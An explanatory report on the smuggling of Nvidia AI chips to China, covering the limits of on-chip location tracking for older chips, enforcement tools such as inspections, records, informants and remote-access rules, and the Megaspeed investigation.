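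Nvidia denied for years that its chips were being smuggled. In November 2025 Jensen Huang told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Nvidia could reasonably argue that little had been proven. Courts have yet to rule on most of the cases in Epoch's list, and one of the few with a guilty plea involved only 1,776 H100s. Nvidia also argued that advertisements for chips don't amount to a working data centre and that it provides no support for diverted chips. The Financial Times found no evidence that Nvidia knew of the sales it investigated. But since Huang's testimony on 3 December 2026, Nvidia and its critics have disagreed mainly about how much smuggling there is. Nvidia's claim that the amount is very small is consistent with the cases proven in court, but not with even the low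 end of Epoch's range.

### What a silent chip proves

A tracking system for new chips would help investigators much less with old ones. Suppose a country has 100,000 old chips that have never reported their location and 20,000 new ones that should report every week, and smugglers have taken 2,000 of the old chips and 200 of the new ones.

In the first week, none of the 200 smuggled new chips reports. Network faults also stop 2 per cent of the other new chips, or 396, from reporting. A new chip that fails to report therefore has a one in three chance of being smuggled, compared with one in 100 for any new chip before the check. If the faults are random and last less than a week, only about eight legitimate chips will miss two reports in a row, so nearly all those that do will be smuggled.

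None of the 100,000 old chips report, whether smuggled or not, so a missing report gives investigators no new information about them. As before, 2 per cent are smuggled. If investigators couldn't tell which chips belonged to the tracking system, they would have more than 100,000 non-reporting chips to consider, of which about one in 46 would be smuggled. To identify the chips in the system, they would first need a list of the new chips' serial numbers, which the makers could provide.

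If inspectors without a baseline count 900 H100s in a data centre, they need records of both purchases and resales to know whether another 100 have gone missing, been lawfully sold or never existed.

### Whether untracked chips cost more

Buyers who want to avoid tracking may eventually pay extra for older chips. That would tempt honest owners to sell to people who ask for no paperwork. There is no good evidence of this yet.

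Smuggled chips cost more than those sold legally. In 2025, Chinese dealers sold racks of restricted Nvidia chips for around $489,000, about 50 per cent above the American price, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*. Epoch puts the usual mark-up at 50 to 100 per cent. But these buyers were paying for chips they couldn't lawfully import, tracked or not. They also wanted the newest models most, which suggests performance mattered more to them than a chip's age.

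Other changes in the market would make a small premium hard to detect. Rents for older chips rose in 2026 because computing power was scarce. In late November, Asian data centres were rushing to offer spare capacity to American customers and rents were falling, according to *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026), on the repost site Freedom Bunker. A fair test would compare two chips of the same model and age in the same country, only one of which had to report its location. That will be possible only once a mandate or Nvidia's own requirement has been in force for a while.

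### Enforcement without tracking on the chip

Several tools work without any new function on the chip, and most of them apply to at least some old chips.

| Tool | Chips already sold | Future sales |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspections | Yes, if the owner and host country allow them | Yes |
| Sales, customs and payment records | Yes, while the records survive | Yes |
| Trackers hidden in shipments | No, unless someone ships the chips again | Selected shipments |
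| Rewards for informants | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on shipments to Southeast Asia | Mainly when chips move or change hands | Yes |
| Rules on remote access | Yes, above a size threshold | Yes |

**Inspections** are the most direct tool, but they show only where the chips are on the day of the visit. One broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to require an inspection by Nvidia staff, yet Epoch lists all 2,400 chips as allegedly diverted. The Supermicro case allegedly involved empty server shells. Unannounced repeat visits would make such tricks harder, but BIS has few people to make them. If each of its 11 overseas officers visited one site a week, they could make about 550 visits a year, but they also have to check many other kinds of goods.

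Payment and shipping records can expose a smuggler long after a sale. US prosecutors accuse two people behind the company ALX Solutions of sending H100s to China. According to The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips*, more than 20 shipments officially went to freight forwarders in Southeast Asia, but the payments came from companies in China and Hong Kong. ALX listed a $28.4 million shipment as going to Singapore, where officials couldn't find the supposed buyer. Comparing payments with delivery addresses could reveal similar cases, including old ones.

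A single serial number can be enough to start a search. A Chinese company pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in Shanghai as security for a loan and included the rack's serial number in the filing. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had made the rack, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Gigabyte at first refused to discuss the buyer. According to Astera's *Gigabyte выяснила происхождение обнаруженных в Китае серверов Nvidia*, Gigabyte later used serial numbers to trace the equipment to its Malaysian customer and a shipment from late 2025, but couldn't explain how it got to China.

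CNAS suggests that BIS use its existing powers to require a notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership. For new chips, this would fill the gap after Gigabyte's sale. For a chip already in Malaysia, it would help only from the next sale onward, and a smuggler wouldn't send the notice.

Checks on buyers can stop some sales, depending on how large an order must be to trigger one. *He Wants This To Go Fast* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), citing Semafor, reports that in January 2026 talks about H200 exports to China, officials wanted sellers to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips, while Nvidia pushed for a threshold in the tens of thousands. Only the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases in Epoch's list clearly involve more than 10,000 chips, so a threshold like Nvidia's would miss most smugglers like those investigators have found so far.

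**Hidden trackers** help investigators follow particular shipments. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers they thought were at high risk of diversion. The trackers can lead investigators to a warehouse or middleman they didn't know about, but they can't help find an H100 that has been running in a data centre since 2023.

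**Informants** can report old sales as well as new ones, and the bill that the Senate passed in May 2026 would give them a share of the fines. CNAS recommends such rewards, modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid informants over $2.2 billion since 2011. The Commission's informants can receive 10 to 30 per cent of a penalty, which implies $7 billion to $22 billion in penalties.

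Chip informants may bring in less money in fines, because a shell company in Singapore can disappear without paying. Rewarding them could still be a cheap way to supplement a small agency. CNAS estimates that smugglers probably made about $140 million from three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year for export enforcement.

**Shipment limits** mostly affect future sales. The licence requirement of November 2026 will make it harder for a smuggler to order new Blackwells through a Malaysian front company. But about 7 million H100e are already outside the United States and China, and with fewer new chips arriving, smugglers will have more reason to try to buy those from their owners.

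Remote-access rules have the most direct effect on chips already in use. The November rule sets a threshold of about 750 H100s for data centres with Chinese customers. It counts chips in linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading chips over several sites. The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, so existing operators would have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

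The rule will probably affect an arrangement in Osaka. The Japanese company Datasection owns about 15,000 Blackwells and has reserved most of them for the Chinese company Tencent for three years, according to ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*, which relays the Financial Times. Even 10,000 Blackwells would be about 30 times the threshold. The arrangement was legal when the companies made it, and a location check would have found every chip where it should be. Datasection can cancel the contract if American rules change, and it expected to find other customers in perhaps a week.

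Some operators will be harder to regulate. Tencent reportedly rents the chips through an intermediary in Tokyo, so officials have to look beyond the name on the contract. The rule also exempts computing used only for certain commercial recommendation systems, and officials may struggle to check what customers are running. The rule may also need a stronger legal basis, since CBS News reports that Nvidia supports a law to give the rule explicit authority. The AI Overwatch Act, part of the same defence package as the Chip Security Act, has provisions on remote access, but Eastland reported on 4 December that Congress had not yet passed the package.

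### The Megaspeed investigation

American officials have used several of these tools on Megaspeed. After two years, they haven't charged the company or publicly established that it smuggled any chips.

Alice Huang, who isn't related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, founded Megaspeed in 2023. Nvidia approved it as a customer within four days, according to IBTimes UK, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, after its monitoring systems picked up suspicious activity. That September, officials visited a data centre run by Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary and found some of the chips still in boxes. They suspected the chips might be going to China but had no firm evidence, according to 聯合新聞網's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國*,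 a Taiwanese summary of New York Times reporting.

Unopened boxes are weak evidence by themselves. The Korea Times reports that Huang told the Senate customers often leave servers in boxes for weeks or months before installing them. Megaspeed's refusal to let Nvidia inspect some shipments is more suspicious. In May 2025, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, department agents inspected Megaspeed with Singapore's police and interviewed Alice Huang, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company.

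The main allegation depends on a gap of about 50,000 chips, the figure in Epoch's list. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had counted equipment containing about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Some of the missing chips may have been in transit, in unopened boxes or with a lawful new owner, and others may have arrived after Nvidia's count. Malaysian trade records include 17,544 Blackwells that Megaspeed imported in November 2025, according to Freedom Bunker's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. If Nvidia counted before they arrived, they would account for about a third of the gap.

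That delivery was worth $787 million and came five months after Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off. The chips may have come from a server maker that had bought them earlier, such as Aivres, which Epoch notes also sold to Megaspeed. Nvidia's ban didn't stop Megaspeed from getting thousands of Nvidia's newest chips.

In November 2026 Bloomberg reported another gap of about 50,000 chips, this time between Megaspeed's shipments and what Nvidia had told the US government, according to LB.ua's *Bloomberg* (2026). The two gaps may have the same cause. If Nvidia left out sales through other companies, some of the chips may be missing only from its report.

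The chips found in Shanghai don't settle the matter either. The company that pledged the Blackwell rack confirmed that it provides services to Megaspeed, and Alice Huang has ties to investors in the data centre. But Bloomberg said it had no evidence that Megaspeed sent Nvidia hardware there. One unnamed source told Bloomberg that some servers at the site first went to Aperia Cloud Services, another Singapore company (Mohan, 2026, *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips*). In July, Singapore's police announced fraud charges against three Aperia companies for allegedly telling server makers that an Aperia company would be the final user. It isn't clear whether those charges cover the servers in Shanghai.

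The investigation may also have been slow for reasons unrelated to tracking. Nvidia's general counsel called the head of BIS in late summer 2025, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and carried by Hindustan Times, *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. In the following weeks, BIS staff needed the head's approval to contact Nvidia. Late that year, the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work. BIS says it follows the rules in all its enforcement. The Justice Department has since sent Nvidia subpoenas, but one person familiar with the matter said the department doesn't regard the company as a target, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

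In November 2026 the Trump administration put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, citing a significant risk that it was involved in diversion. Showing a significant risk is a much lower standard than proving a crime. The listing restricts what Megaspeed can buy, but it doesn't recover any chips the company may have lost. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs.

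That count could settle the question if it includes serial numbers and someone outside the company checks it against the records of Nvidia and the server makers. Investigators could then look for each missing chip in Megaspeed's boxes or ask for proof of a lawful resale. The Commerce Department requested Nvidia's part of those records in May 2025, though Bloomberg reports that the account Nvidia gave BIS later that year was incomplete.
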